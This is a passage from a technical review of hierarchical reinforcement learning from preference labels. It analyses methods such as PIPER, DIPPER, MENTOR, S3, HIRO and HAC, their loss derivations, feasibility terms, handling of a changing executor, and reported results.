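$$r_{\text{total}} = r_s + \lambda V^L(s,g),$$

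plus a bonus for varied choices and a term that doesn't depend on the subgoal. Here $r_s$ is the 0 or −1 from the environment. The program then labels pairs by comparing totals of $r_{\text{total}}$.

The weight $\lambda$ is between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, depending on the task. Even if every subgoal had an executor value of −100, eight subgoals at the largest weight would change a total by only 0.08, while one more decision at the goal changes it by 1. As written, the term can do little except break ties, but a broken tie still produces a full preference label. A sequence that is ahead by 0.001 because its subgoals were slightly easier gets the same label as one that reached the goal when the other didn't.

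This is hard to reconcile with one of the paper's experiments, in which performance was worse when $\lambda$ was too small. If the term only breaks ties, any smaller positive weight would break them the same way. The experiments may also have used the term elsewhere, for example by adding it directly to the planner's reward.

### Results on five simulated tasks

The tasks were moving a robot arm's gripper through a four-room maze, picking up a block and placing it, pushing a block, fitting a hollow block over a post, and opening a microwave door in a kitchen. An episode lasted from 50 to 225 time steps, and the planner issued a subgoal every 7 to 15 steps. Singh and colleagues trained each method five times, with a different random seed each time. In every task except the maze, the executor also learned to imitate a single human demonstration, which is the only human data in PIPER itself.

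PIPER achieved success rates above 50% on difficult tasks where most of the alternatives made no significant progress. The paper gives more precise rates only as curves.

| Alternative | How it differs from PIPER | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HIER | ordinary two-level training, no preference labels | PIPER clearly better |
| HAC | two-level; relabels stored decisions as if the executor were optimal | PIPER clearly better |
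| RFLAT | one level, with the same kind of automatic labels and hindsight relabelling | PIPER clearly better |
| FLAT | one level, sparse reward | no significant progress |
| DAC | one level, learns from a demonstration | no significant progress |
| RAPS | the planner chooses among hand-designed skills | better than PIPER in the maze, no progress elsewhere |
| SAC-Dense | one level, with a detailed hand-written reward | better in the maze and at pushing, worse at pick-and-place and in the kitchen |

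Singh and colleagues also removed parts of PIPER one at a time. Without the feasibility term, PIPER did much worse at pick-and-place and pushing but only slightly worse on the other tasks. Hindsight relabelling sped up training considerably on those two tasks and helped a little in the maze and the kitchen. Training was less stable without the smoothed copy of the reward model.

None of these tests removes the comparisons alone. HIER lacks both the reward model and PIPER's other additions, so any of these could explain PIPER's lead. A more informative baseline would keep the hindsight goals and the feasibility term but fit a reward to the numerical totals instead of the labels.

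The paper describes one baseline, a version of the single-level method PEBBLE, as using actual human preferences. This baseline did poorly on every task, but the paper doesn't report how many labels it used or who gave them, and its agent had no planner. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether people could have supplied PIPER's labels.

### Does the executor still affect the reward?

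Singh and colleagues claim that the executor's behaviour does not affect the learned reward, and that rescoring therefore eliminates the non-stationarity usually found when a planner learns from old experience. Rescoring does remove one source of non-stationarity. A stored reward reflects what the executor did at the time, perhaps thousands of episodes ago, and the reward model replaces it with a score on the current scale.

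But the executor affects the reward model's training labels, because the program decides which sequence is better based on where the executor finished. If an early executor keeps getting stuck in a doorway, sequences that send it through the doorway lose their comparisons, and the reward model learns to give that subgoal a low score. The published algorithm adds new labels to its dataset but never removes or recomputes old ones, so those comparisons still count after the executor has learned to get through. The feasibility term depends on the executor even more directly, through $V^L$. According to the paper, non-stationary reward models cause the instability that the smoothed copy reduces.

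The stored transitions are also unchanged. Suppose the planner once told the robot to go through the doorway and the robot stayed on the near side. The planner's update adds the new score to the discounted value of the next state, which is still recorded as the near side. If the near side is worth −10 and the far side −2, the update uses −10. If the current executor gets through 90% of the time, the correct value would be −2.8. Earlier methods for a changing executor (section 5) alter these stored decisions instead.

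The paper also says that its reward encourages feasible subgoals, which conflicts with the claim that the reward is independent of the executor. Whether a subgoal is feasible depends on the executor, so an independent reward couldn't favour feasible subgoals.

Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues keep the two kinds of information apart in *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They fit one reward model to comparisons of outcomes, such as how far an object moved during a grasp, and train a second model to predict those outcome scores from the situation and the chosen motion. This is the arrangement recommended in section 2 for plans A and B. A preference between two outcomes stays valid when the robot improves, so only the second model has to be refitted, which takes new runs but no new labels. However, someone has to choose the features that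 describe an outcome. Pinsler and colleagues generated the preference labels artificially, so their experiments don't show whether people would judge outcomes by those features.

### People comparing subgoals

Bougie and Ichise made labelling easier by showing annotators single subgoals instead of sequences. An annotator saw an image of the current state and images of two possible subgoals, and had five seconds to pick one, call them equal or say that they couldn't be compared. The three annotators were friends and colleagues with no special expertise, who had each tried the task for an hour.

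To measure the reward model's uncertainty, the program ran it 500 times with different parts of the network switched off at random, and requested a comparison only if the scores varied enough. The second subgoal in the pair was the planner's next most likely choice, so people didn't have to compare every possible subgoal.

The limit was 3,000 queries per training run for Atari video games, 750 for robot-arm tasks and 50 to 200 for small grid worlds. On the pick-and-place task, the program used an average of 156. Annotators averaged 1.6 seconds per query, so 3,000 queries would take about 80 minutes. That seems practical for one training run, though annotators would need longer to compare whole sequences like those PIPER uses.

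The annotators judged subgoals before the executor had tried them, and the question didn't specify which executor to assume. An hour of playing would have taught them how hard a subgoal is for a person, which may be quite different from how hard it is for the agent. The training method partly makes up for this. The planner's reward is a weighted sum of the environment return after the subgoal was chosen, weighted 0.7, and the score learned from people, weighted 0.3. A subgoal that people like but the executor can't reach therefore gets little reward from the environment return, which has the larger weight.

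On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, the method averaged 19,914 points over ten runs. An earlier single-level method that combined demonstrations with comparisons of short clips scored 2,829. Bougie and Ichise estimate that their method needed about half as many labels as methods of that type. Their agent also had a hierarchy and a curiosity bonus, which rewards the executor for reaching unfamiliar states, so these results don't isolate the effect of comparing subgoals instead of clips. Their version with curiosity but no human preferences is a better test. It learned quickly at first but fell behind as choosing the next subgoal became harder.

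They also replaced the annotators with a neural network that predicted the average game score the agent would earn after pursuing each subgoal.

| Game | Human labels | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 19,914 | 13,125 |
| *Private Eye* | 68,874 | 46,601 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,100 | 2,947 |
| *Pitfall* | 1,288 | 611 |
| *Seaquest* | 17,143 | 14,286 |
| *Solaris* | 3,996 | 3,804 |

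Bougie and Ichise describe the results as similar in most games, with people clearly better in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*. The gap in *Private Eye* is also large, at 48%. They attribute the difference to the long wait for rewards, which makes the average score hard to predict. A person can see that a key is probably worth picking up before the agent has ever used one.

Human labels were still useful when some were wrong. When the researchers made 20% of them wrong, the score on *Montezuma's Revenge* fell to 15,028, still above the score with automatic labels. Human labels with this error rate also beat automatic labels on *Private Eye* and *Pitfall*, but not on *Gravitar*. In a separate test, a person told only the controls disagreed with the expert on 3% to 11% of subgoal comparisons, depending on the game, and on 9% to 21% of questions about the best immediate action. This supports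 asking people about subgoals when they don't know the task well.

### A limit on how far the planner can reach

Zhou and colleagues worried that people might prefer whichever subgoal is closest to the final goal, and that a planner trained on those preferences would soon give the executor the whole task as a single subgoal. Their method, MENTOR, uses the preference labels to choose a direction and a separate limit to keep the next subgoal within reach.

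A second network learns the distance $d$ from the robot's current position to a subgoal, measured by the number of time steps between them and scaled from 0 to 1. The training data assigns a distance of 1 to subgoals that the executor failed to reach. The planner then maximises

$$\hat r(s,g,g^*) - w\,\max\{d-c,\,0\},$$

where $c$ is the current limit and $w$ is a penalty weight that adjusts itself during training. With a limit of 0.3 and a weight of 5, a subgoal that people score at 0.9 but that lies at distance 0.6 is worth −0.6. One that they score at 0.5 at distance 0.2 keeps its 0.5. The program regularly tests the executor on the planner's subgoals, and raises the limit if it succeeds often enough or lowers it if it fails too often.

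This makes idealized-execution labels safer to use, since the limit follows the executor's measured ability and the annotator doesn't have to know what the executor can do. MENTOR also draws its comparisons from recent episodes, so fewer of them concern subgoals that the planner has stopped using. In a four-room maze, the planner's subgoals followed a route through the rooms when the limit was applied. Without the limit, they moved quickly to the final goal and gave the executor little guidance.

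Most of MENTOR's results use labels from a script. In one experiment, a small number of these labels gave most of the benefit. Training without labels took an average of 3,522 episodes to reach 100% success. Ten labels every 100 episodes, about 180 in total, cut that to 1,820. Fifty labels every 25 episodes, about 2,800 in total, cut it to 1,406.

Zhou and colleagues used human labels in only two tasks, the maze and block pushing. Learning was about as fast as with scripted labels, and faster than with no labels. They conclude that scripted labels could replace human ones in their other experiments, but they ran the human version only once per task, compared with five runs for each alternative. They note that the executor completes the tasks on its own during testing. The success rates therefore show that the labels helped to train the executor, but don't show whether the planner learned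 to make plans people would prefer.

### What each script replaces

People and the MENTOR script disagreed on 10% to 20% of pairs. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to human error and subjectivity, but the person could have been right in some cases. In the pushing task, the script picks whichever subgoal is closer to the final goal, so a person who chose the farther one because it was easier to reach would count as mistaken.

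The automatic labels in these studies also measure different things. MENTOR's script does not take the executor into account, so its labels are a form of idealized-execution feedback. The network that replaced Bougie and Ichise's annotators predicts what the agent would score from its own experience, which is closer to current-execution feedback. PIPER's program compares what happened in two particular runs and uses the executor's value function to separate near-ties. If people agreed with one of these labelling methods, that would not justify using another.

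All of them also need a predefined measure of success. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that people might prefer a safe path that avoids hitting walls, which their labels can't capture unless the designer adds a reward for safety. This is a serious limitation, because the main reason to ask people is to learn preferences that no one has managed to write as a reward.

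## Training the planner directly on preferences and keeping its subgoals achievable

PIPER fits a reward model to the preference labels and then trains the planner on its scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, skips the reward model and adjusts the policy directly to match the labels. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applies DPO to a planner. Its method, DIPPER, also includes a term meant to keep subgoals within the executor's reach. Whether the term does this depends on one sign in the training loss, which appears to be reversed in an earlier version of the paper.

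### How a policy can stand in for a reward model

DPO starts from the problem of finding a policy that earns a high reward $r$ while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away. For a single choice, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(g \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(g \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(r(s,g)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

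$$r(s,g) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(g \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(g \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. $Z(s)$ is the same for two subgoals in the same state, so it cancels, and the probability that a judge prefers $g^1$ to $g^2$ becomes

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(g^1 \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(g^1 \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(g^2 \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(g^2 \mid s)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

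Training then fits the policy to the labels with the same cross-entropy loss that would otherwise fit a reward model.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to pick either of two subgoals and $\beta$ is 1. A policy that picks the first subgoal three times as often as the second implies that judges prefer the first 75% of the time. If they actually prefer it 90% of the time, training raises the ratio to 9 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same labels would raise it to 81 to 1.

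For a language model, the reference is usually the model before preference training. A robot's planner normally has no such starting point. DIPPER's loss leaves out the reference, which is equivalent to using a uniform one, so $\beta$ becomes the weight on a bonus for varied choices.

### Putting the executor into the planner's problem

Singh and colleagues describe the planner and executor as a bilevel optimization problem, in which the solution to one problem forms part of another:

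$$\max_{\pi^H} J\big(\pi^H, \pi^L_*(\pi^H)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi^L_*(\pi^H) = \arg\max_{\pi^L} V^L(\pi^H).$$

The planner should do as well as possible when paired with the best executor for its subgoals. Solving this directly would require training an optimal executor for every candidate planner.

Singh and colleagues replace the inner problem with the constraint $V^L(s,g) - V^L_*(s,g) \ge 0$. Here $V^L(s,g)$ is the current executor's value function, which PIPER also uses, and $V^L_*(s,g)$ is the value that the best executor would have. Since the current executor can't outperform the best one, the constraint holds only when the two values are equal. They apply it only to the states and subgoals that the planner visits, and turn it into a penalty with weight $\lambda$.

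Let $d(s,g) = V^L_*(s,g) - V^L(s,g)$ be the executor's shortfall. The planner's reward for a decision is then $r - \lambda d$, plus the bonus for varied choices. Let $V^H(s)$ be the planner's long-run value from state $s$. The best planner for this reward satisfies

$$\beta \log \pi^H(g_t \mid s_t, g^*) = r_t - \lambda d_t + V^H(s_{t+1}) - V^H(s_t).$$

Solving for $r_t$ and adding up the decisions in a sequence makes the intermediate values cancel, leaving

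$$\sum_t r_t = V^H(s_0) + \sum_t \big[\beta \log \pi^H(g_t \mid s_t, g^*) + \lambda d_t\big].$$

If both sequences start in the same state and have the same final goal, $V^H(s_0)$ also cancels. When a judge prefers the first sequence, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\sum_t \big[\beta \log \pi^H(g^1_t) + \lambda d^1_t\big] - \sum_t \big[\beta \log \pi^H(g^2_t) + \lambda d^2_t\big]\right),$$

with the states and final goal omitted for brevity.

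The plus sign in front of $\lambda d$ may look like a reward for falling short, but it has the opposite effect. Write $\Delta$ for the first sequence's total minus the second's, and $\Delta R$ for the difference in score that the labels imply. Fitting the loss makes $\beta\,\Delta\log\pi^H + \lambda\,\Delta d$ equal to $\Delta R$, so

$$\beta\,\Delta\log\pi^H = \Delta R - \lambda\,\Delta d.$$

A larger shortfall makes the planner less likely to issue the sequence.

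### Where the derivation is fragile

The cancellation of $V^H(s_0)$ matters in practice because the experiments randomise the maze walls, the block's position and the final goal. If one sequence starts beside the goal and the other starts across the maze, the first will probably be preferred regardless of its subgoals, but the loss would still raise their probability. Comparing only sequences with matching starts and goals would avoid this.

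The derivation also treats the next state as certain once the planner has chosen a subgoal. That is reasonable for a language model, where the next state is the existing text plus the new word. For a planner, the next state depends on how the executor performs. If the outcome is random, the total reward gains another term:

$$\sum_t \big[V^H(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\,V^H(s_{t+1})\big].$$

This term measures luck. It is positive for a sequence in which the executor happened to get through a difficult doorway, and the loss credits that luck to the planner's choices. Singh and colleagues list random transitions among the obstacles to using DPO in robotics, but an earlier version of their derivation uses the next state's value without averaging over possible outcomes.

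### The sign of the feasibility term

The DIPPER paper has gone through several versions since 2024, and Singh and colleagues published it at the ICLR conference in 2026. Equation 15 of version 3 adds the executor's value to the log-probability:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta\log\pi^H + \lambda\,\Delta V^L\big).$$

Fitting this loss gives

$$\beta\,\Delta\log\pi^H = \Delta R - \lambda\,\Delta V^L,$$

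which lowers the probability of the sequence that the executor finds easier. Suppose judges like two sequences equally, the executor's total values for them are 10 and 4, $\beta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The fitted log-probability difference is −3, so the planner would issue the easier sequence about one-twentieth as often as the harder one. With the intended sign, it would issue the easier one about 20 times as often.

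The error seems to come from using two different rewards. The derivation adds $\lambda V^L$ to the reward that judges' preferences are supposed to reflect, but links the planner's probabilities to the reward without that term. The resulting loss would suit judges who had already given extra credit for easy subgoals, and training would then remove that credit from the planner.

The latest version fixes this by keeping both executor values in the loss, so the fitted planner favours a small shortfall. The first paper on the method, *DIPPER* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), also favoured a small shortfall, using a reference policy proportional to $\exp(m(V^L - V^L_*))$, where $m$ is a positive constant. Apart from the normalising constants, dividing the planner's probabilities by that reference gives the same kind of term, with $\lambda = \beta m$.

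Experiments can show whether the term helped as programmed, but not which formula the program used. Removing the term reduced performance, and so did making $\lambda$ too small. This is some evidence that the program used the intended sign, since a term that favoured harder subgoals should hurt performance more as its weight increased.

Another possible explanation is that the reversed sign helps by putting more weight on rare successes, even though it does nothing to make subgoals achievable. The executor's value doesn't depend on the planner's parameters, so the term changes only the size of the update. For any labelled pair, the update still raises the preferred sequence's probability and lowers the other's. With the reversed sign, updates are larger when the preferred sequence was harder for the executor. Running the same program with the sign flipped, and recording how often the executor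 reached each subgoal, would distinguish between these explanations.

### Results without human judges

The first paper's overview shows a human annotator supplying the labels, but Singh and colleagues simulated them in the experiments because they considered it too expensive to collect enough human feedback. The labelling program works like PIPER's, but scores each planner decision 1 or 0 instead of 0 or −1.

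As in PIPER, the labels depend on where the executor finished, so they can't be fully independent of it, though the paper describes them as stationary and executor-independent. A person giving idealized-execution feedback could supply labels that fit that description, but no one did so in this work.

The tasks are four of PIPER's five: the maze, pick-and-place, pushing and the kitchen. Training lasted between 630,000 and 1.35 million time steps, with five random seeds for each method. On every task except the maze, the executor again had one human demonstration to imitate, and the baselines had the same help.

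Singh and colleagues claim improvements of up to 40% over the best existing methods on the three harder tasks. They report success rates as curves and don't make clear whether the 40% is in percentage points or a relative gain. It is presumably in percentage points, because they also say that other methods made no meaningful progress, and a relative gain of 40% would raise a success rate of, say, 5% to only 7%.

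Three baselines, HAC, RAPS and SAGA, did better than DIPPER in the maze. SAGA uses a second network to match subgoals to the current executor. RAPS had a considerable advantage because its only hand-designed skill in the maze moved the gripper straight towards the subgoal, so its planner had a competent executor from the start.

DIPPER without the value term did worse than the full version but still beat the earlier methods on the harder tasks. It learns from the same sparse success signal as HIER, the ordinary two-level baseline, but turns that signal into comparisons instead of using it as a reward. Its lead over HIER suggests that something about this change helps in simulation, but doesn't show that human comparisons would help in the same way.

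The paper also introduces two measures of feasibility. The first is the average distance between the planner's subgoal and the place the executor reaches. In 100 test runs at various stages of training, this distance was consistently smaller for DIPPER than for HIER, and the gap remained after training. The second uses the executor's Q-function, which estimates the reward an action will lead to while the executor pursues a subgoal.

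Neither measure shows whether the subgoals are useful. A planner that always set the robot's current position as the subgoal would score very well on distance. The Q-function is only the executor's estimate and is closely related to the value that DIPPER uses in training, so it is a weak independent check. Singh and colleagues also treat small distances as evidence that non-stationarity has fallen. A more direct test would be to give the executor the same subgoals at different stages of training and measure how much the results changed.

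### What each term would choose

The executor's value and its shortfall sound like similar ways to measure feasibility, but they favour different subgoals. DIPPER's executor earns 1 for each time step it spends at its subgoal. Suppose it has 15 steps, and ignore discounting and the bonus for varied choices:

| Subgoal | Best executor's value | Current executor's value | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
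| the robot's present position | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 steps away, always reached | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 steps away, reached 40% of the time | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| impossible to reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A term that rewards high executor value ranks these subgoals from top to bottom. It discourages impossible subgoals but also favours doing nothing. If judges prefer moving 10 steps to staying put in 73% of labels, a difference of 1 point, then a weight of 0.1 on the executor's value cancels that preference. Any larger weight makes the planner more likely to leave the robot where it is, even if the executor could make the move perfectly.

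The shortfall doesn't have this bias towards nearby subgoals. It penalises a subgoal only if the executor could learn to reach it more reliably. But it doesn't penalise an impossible subgoal, because even the best executor can't reach it. The constraint makes sense if every subgoal is reachable, an assumption that Yan and Lipton also needed in section 2. Without that assumption, idealized-execution labels could favour an impossible subgoal, and the shortfall term wouldn't stop the planner from issuing it.

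Estimating the shortfall is also difficult, because the best executor isn't available during training. The paper's pseudocode updates the executor's value function several times before each planner update, apparently to approximate the best value. If the executor has stopped improving, those updates may change the value function very little, and the estimated shortfall would then be small even if the executor was still poor.

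Too much weight on the shortfall can also override people's preferences. Suppose judges prefer a safe route by 3 points, so they choose it 95% of the time, but each of its four subgoals has a shortfall of 3. The total penalty is $12\lambda$, so the planner will favour the other route if that one has no shortfall and $\lambda$ is above 0.25. The executor would then get little practice on the safe route, which could keep the shortfall high. Singh and colleagues found that too large a $\lambda$ can produce degenerate solutions, though their experiments didn't include human preferences.

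A threshold would interfere less. An earlier version of DIPPER required the executor's value to be at least $\delta$, which should leave the planner free to choose among all subgoals that meet this threshold. But it implemented the requirement as a fixed penalty, so the loss subtracted the same amount, $\lambda\delta$, for every decision in both sequences, and these amounts cancelled. The remaining term pushed to change the executor's value whatever its level. MENTOR avoids this by penalising only the distance beyond its limit.

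### Adding feasibility or multiplying by it

SayCan, a 2022 system for robots that follow spoken or written requests, chose each skill by multiplying two estimates. A language model estimated how useful the skill would be for the request, and a value function estimated the chance that the robot could complete it from its current state. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product, then repeated the process. The usefulness estimate came from the language model's probabilities for text, so SayCan didn't require preference labels on plans.

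Multiplying usefulness by the probability of success makes sense if usefulness measures what a subgoal is worth when it succeeds, and failure is worth nothing. For plans A and B in section 2, this gives the correct expected values of 4 and 6.3. Adding a success bonus instead gives $10 + 0.4\lambda$ for A and $7 + 0.9\lambda$ for B, which ranks them correctly only if $\lambda$ is above 6. Addition can also favour an impossible subgoal if its reward is large enough. A subgoal worth 20 with no chance of success would beat B unless $\lambda$ was above 14.4, but multiplication would always score it 0.

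However, a reward model fitted to comparisons can't simply replace SayCan's usefulness score. Comparisons of equal length leave an arbitrary constant in the scores. Subtracting 7 from the scores for both successes leaves A with 3 and B with 0. Multiplying these by the success rates gives 1.2 and 0, so A now comes first even though the judge's preferences haven't changed. The designer would need to score failure on the same scale and calculate the full expected value. An additive term doesn't have this particular problem, because the constant cancels.

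The chance that the executor reaches a subgoal also doesn't measure how serious a failure would be. Missing a subgoal by a few centimetres may be harmless, but pushing a block into the wrong corner may make the final goal unreachable.

### Choosing subgoals with predictable results

In *S3*, Srivastava and Jerath (2026) look at the range of places where the executor may finish. In their example, a robot could reach a narrow doorway or a hallway junction, but it reaches the junction more consistently, so their method encourages the planner to choose the junction. The method learns from the environment's reward, without preference labels.

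A neural network predicts the distribution of states that the executor may reach by the end of its turn. The distribution is a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, because a push can lead to different results, such as a cleared path or a jammed block. The method then adds up the variance in every dimension of the predicted state. This total includes the spread within each cluster and the distance between clusters.

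Variance can be low even when the executor consistently misses the subgoal. If it always stops at the same point 2 metres short, the variance is zero. If it usually lands within half a metre of another subgoal, the variance is higher although the result is better. S3 is partly protected because it builds on HRAC, which restricts the planner to nearby subgoals. Srivastava and Jerath mention the average squared distance from the subgoal as an alternative measure, which would penalise consistent failure.

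They add the variance penalty through potential-based reward shaping, which is designed to speed up learning without changing the best policy. The planner receives the discounted change in a potential $\Phi = -\beta\Psi$, where $\Psi$ is the variance and $\beta$ is now the penalty's weight. Most of these changes cancel over an episode, so if this works as intended, the planner is not permanently biased towards easy subgoals, unlike one trained with DIPPER's fixed penalty.

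S3's formula needs as much care with signs as DIPPER's. The shaping reward is

$$\gamma\Phi(s_{t+c},g_{t+c}) - \Phi(s_t,g_t),$$

where $c$ is the number of time steps between planner decisions. The second part equals $+\beta\Psi(s_t,g_t)$, so it gives the current subgoal a bonus for being unpredictable. A planner would have to subtract that bonus when comparing subgoals. The pseudocode computes the potentials one decision later, which puts the penalty on the subgoal that caused the variance and returns most of it at the following decision. Anyone implementing the method should therefore check the timing carefully.

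Srivastava and Jerath tested S3 with a simulated four-legged robot, training each method for 5 million time steps with five seeds. HIRO is the method that Nachum and colleagues introduced in the work described in section 1. The results are mean success rates with standard errors:

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant Fall: push a block into a gap and cross it | 37.4% ± 5.4 | 5.9% ± 5.9 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
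| Ant Push: move a block out of the way | 18.6% ± 10.7 | 13.4% ± 10.1 | 18.0% ± 18.0 |
| Ant Maze: walk through a maze | 82.7% ± 2.4 | 79.0% ± 6.7 | 83.2% ± 3.9 |

S3 has a clear advantage only in Ant Fall, where dropping the block in the wrong place is irreversible. Its claimed advantage in Ant Push is a lead of just 0.6 percentage points over HRAC. HRAC's mean success rate on that task equals its standard error, so one of its five runs succeeded about 90% of the time and the other four never did. Five seeds are too few to rank the methods on Ant Push.

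In the maze, predicting the executor's results made little difference. Srivastava and Jerath also varied how often the planner issued a subgoal on this task. An interval of 10 time steps gave the shortest routes, while intervals of 50 or more made learning unstable. An interval of 5 did worse than 10, even though shorter intervals should make the executor's results easier to predict.

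## When the executor changes during training

A preference label applies to the executor the judge had in mind. In section 2, a judge who allowed for the current executor preferred plan A to plan B with probability 0.09, because A's expected value was 4 and B's was 6.3. Suppose training then raises A's success rate from 40% to 80% and leaves B's at 90%. A is now worth 8, and the same judge prefers it with probability 0.85. Most of the old labels now favour the wrong plan, even though the judge made no mistake and has the same values.

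Adding new labels corrects this slowly if the old ones stay in the dataset. With 1,000 labels from each period, A wins about 47% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to all of them still puts B slightly ahead. It takes nearly 1,200 new labels for every 1,000 old ones to give A a majority, and even then A's fitted lead is close to zero, whereas its true lead is 1.7. These figures are calculated from the Bradley-Terry formula, not measured in an experiment with people.

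### A changed reward and a changed next state

For each decision, the planner's update rule in section 1 uses the reward collected along the way, the number of time steps, and the state in which the executor stopped. Executor training can change all three. Suppose a robot used to hit the wall three times on its way to a doorway, with a reward of −1 for each hit, and now hits nothing. The reward for that subgoal rises from −3 to 0, although the robot ends up in the same place. If the robot used to stop short of the doorway and now gets through, the next state changes, and so does the value of every later decision.

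Correcting only the reward, as PIPER's rescoring does, leaves the outdated next state in place (section 3).

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) points out another source of non-stationarity. An executor that is still learning varies its actions randomly to explore, so a subgoal's results also depend on how much the executor is exploring at the time.

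### Changing the subgoal to fit the result

HIRO, the method of Nachum and colleagues, keeps old experience but changes the subgoal recorded with it. The program looks for a subgoal that would make the current executor do what the old one did:

1. It takes a stored decision, including every state and action during the $k$ time steps that followed.
2. It lists ten candidate subgoals: the original one, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change.
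3. For each candidate $\tilde g$, it calculates which actions the current executor would choose in the stored states, and compares them with the stored actions.
4. It replaces the original subgoal with the candidate that gives the closest match, and trains the planner on the result.

The score in step 3 is the log-probability of the old actions, which, up to a constant, is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+k-1}\big\lVert a_i-\pi^L(s_i,\tilde g_i)\big\rVert^2,$$

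where $\pi^L(s_i,\tilde g_i)$ is the action that the current executor would choose before any random variation. Because a subgoal is a desired change in position, the program recalculates what remains of it at each time step.

Suppose the planner asked for a move of 5 metres and the old executor managed 2. If the current executor is accurate, the best match is a request for about 2 metres. If it covers only half the distance requested, the best match is about 4. The recorded reward and next state stay the same, since they show what happened. The match can be poor if none of the ten candidates would make the current executor behave like the old one.

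HAC, the method of Levy and colleagues, always records the state the robot reached as the subgoal. If the robot starts in state $s_0$, receives a subgoal and ends in $s_1$ after its allotted steps, the program replaces the original subgoal with $s_1$. The planner's reward is 0 if $s_1$ achieves the final goal and −1 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the route, because nobody knows which route a perfect executor would have taken. The record looks as though the planner had chosen $s_1$ and a perfect executor had reached it, so later changes to the executor don't make the record out of date. Like PIPER, HAC also applies hindsight relabelling to the final goal.

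The robot reached every subgoal in these records, so the planner can't learn from them alone that a subgoal is out of reach. HAC therefore also tests some subgoals. As *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) explains, it stores a penalty if the current executor can't reach the subgoal in the attempts allowed. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) gives a two-level version in which the user sets the penalty and how often subgoals are tested. The penalties bring back some non-stationarity, since a penalty stored early in training can remain after the executor has learned to reach the subgoal.

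HIRO's records describe the current executor, much as current-execution feedback does, while HAC's describe a perfect one, as idealized-execution feedback does. Without any tests, HAC's approach would value plan A at 10 and plan B at 7 throughout training. That ranking is right if A's success rate eventually reaches 80%, but wrong if it stays at 40%.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour either method. Levy and colleagues report that HAC outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) reports that HIRO's way of relabelling subgoals outperformed HAC's in a U-shaped maze, averaged over at least five runs. Agents learned faster with either kind of relabelling than with none. The results may be compatible, because Levy and colleagues compared complete algorithms and attribute part of HAC's advantage to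 the substituted final goals, which HIRO lacks. All these experiments used automatic rewards.

Either method could also relabel the subgoals in preference data. If a person compared recordings of two runs, their preference remains valid after relabelling because they judged what happened, not the recorded subgoals. A preference between the subgoals themselves doesn't carry over, because the person never saw the replacements.

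### Which human judgements survive

There are four main ways to handle preference labels when the executor changes:

| Option | Human judgements that remain usable | What a new executor requires |
|---|---|---|
| Add new labels and keep the old ones | those about plans whose results haven't changed; the others bias the reward model | new labels, in large numbers |
| Discard old labels | recent ones only | new labels |
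| Give the reward model information about the executor | all, if each label records which executor the judge assumed | measurements of the new executor |
| Score outcomes and recalculate each plan's value | all comparisons of outcomes | new runs of each plan |

Discarding labels by age is simple but wasteful. If the executor's results on B and a third plan haven't changed, an old comparison of those two is still valid. A program that tracked success rates could discard only the labels for plans whose rates had changed.

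Including the executor in the reward model's input saves more labels, but a version number wouldn't help much with a new executor, because the reward model would have no labels for that version. A measured success rate is more useful. Suppose judges preferred A with probability 0.09 when its success rate was 40%, a gap of −2.3, and 0.43 when it was 60%, a gap of −0.3. A reward model in which value rises linearly with the success rate would predict a gap of 1.7 at 80%, which gives the correct probability of 0.85 without new labels. But the recorded rate has to be the one the judge had in mind, which may differ from the measured one.

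Scoring outcomes, as Pinsler and colleagues do (section 3), avoids that problem because it requires remeasuring only the success rates. The estimated gap of 1.7 would have a standard error of about 0.45 with 100 new runs of each plan, but about 1.4 with 10 runs, which is too large to rank the plans reliably.

This seems the best option when runs are easy to collect and people can judge the outcomes. It won't work if the labels train the planner directly, as in DIPPER, because there are no separate outcome scores to reuse. It can also fail if the new executor does something the old one never did. A stronger robot might finish the push but damage the block, and the reward model would have to estimate how much people mind without any labels for such damage. People would then need to label the new kind of outcome, but their earlier judgements would still be valid.

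Idealized-execution labels also survive any change of executor, but they still can't rank the plans without a comparison between success and failure (section 2).

### Freezing the executor

The most direct way to avoid the problem is to stop training the executor. *Kimi K2.5* does this in Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (section 1). The developers say that if the orchestrator and its sub-agents were trained together, it would be unclear which of them deserved credit for a result, and training would be unstable.

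The orchestrator's reward for a solution $y$ to task $x$ is

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y)=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

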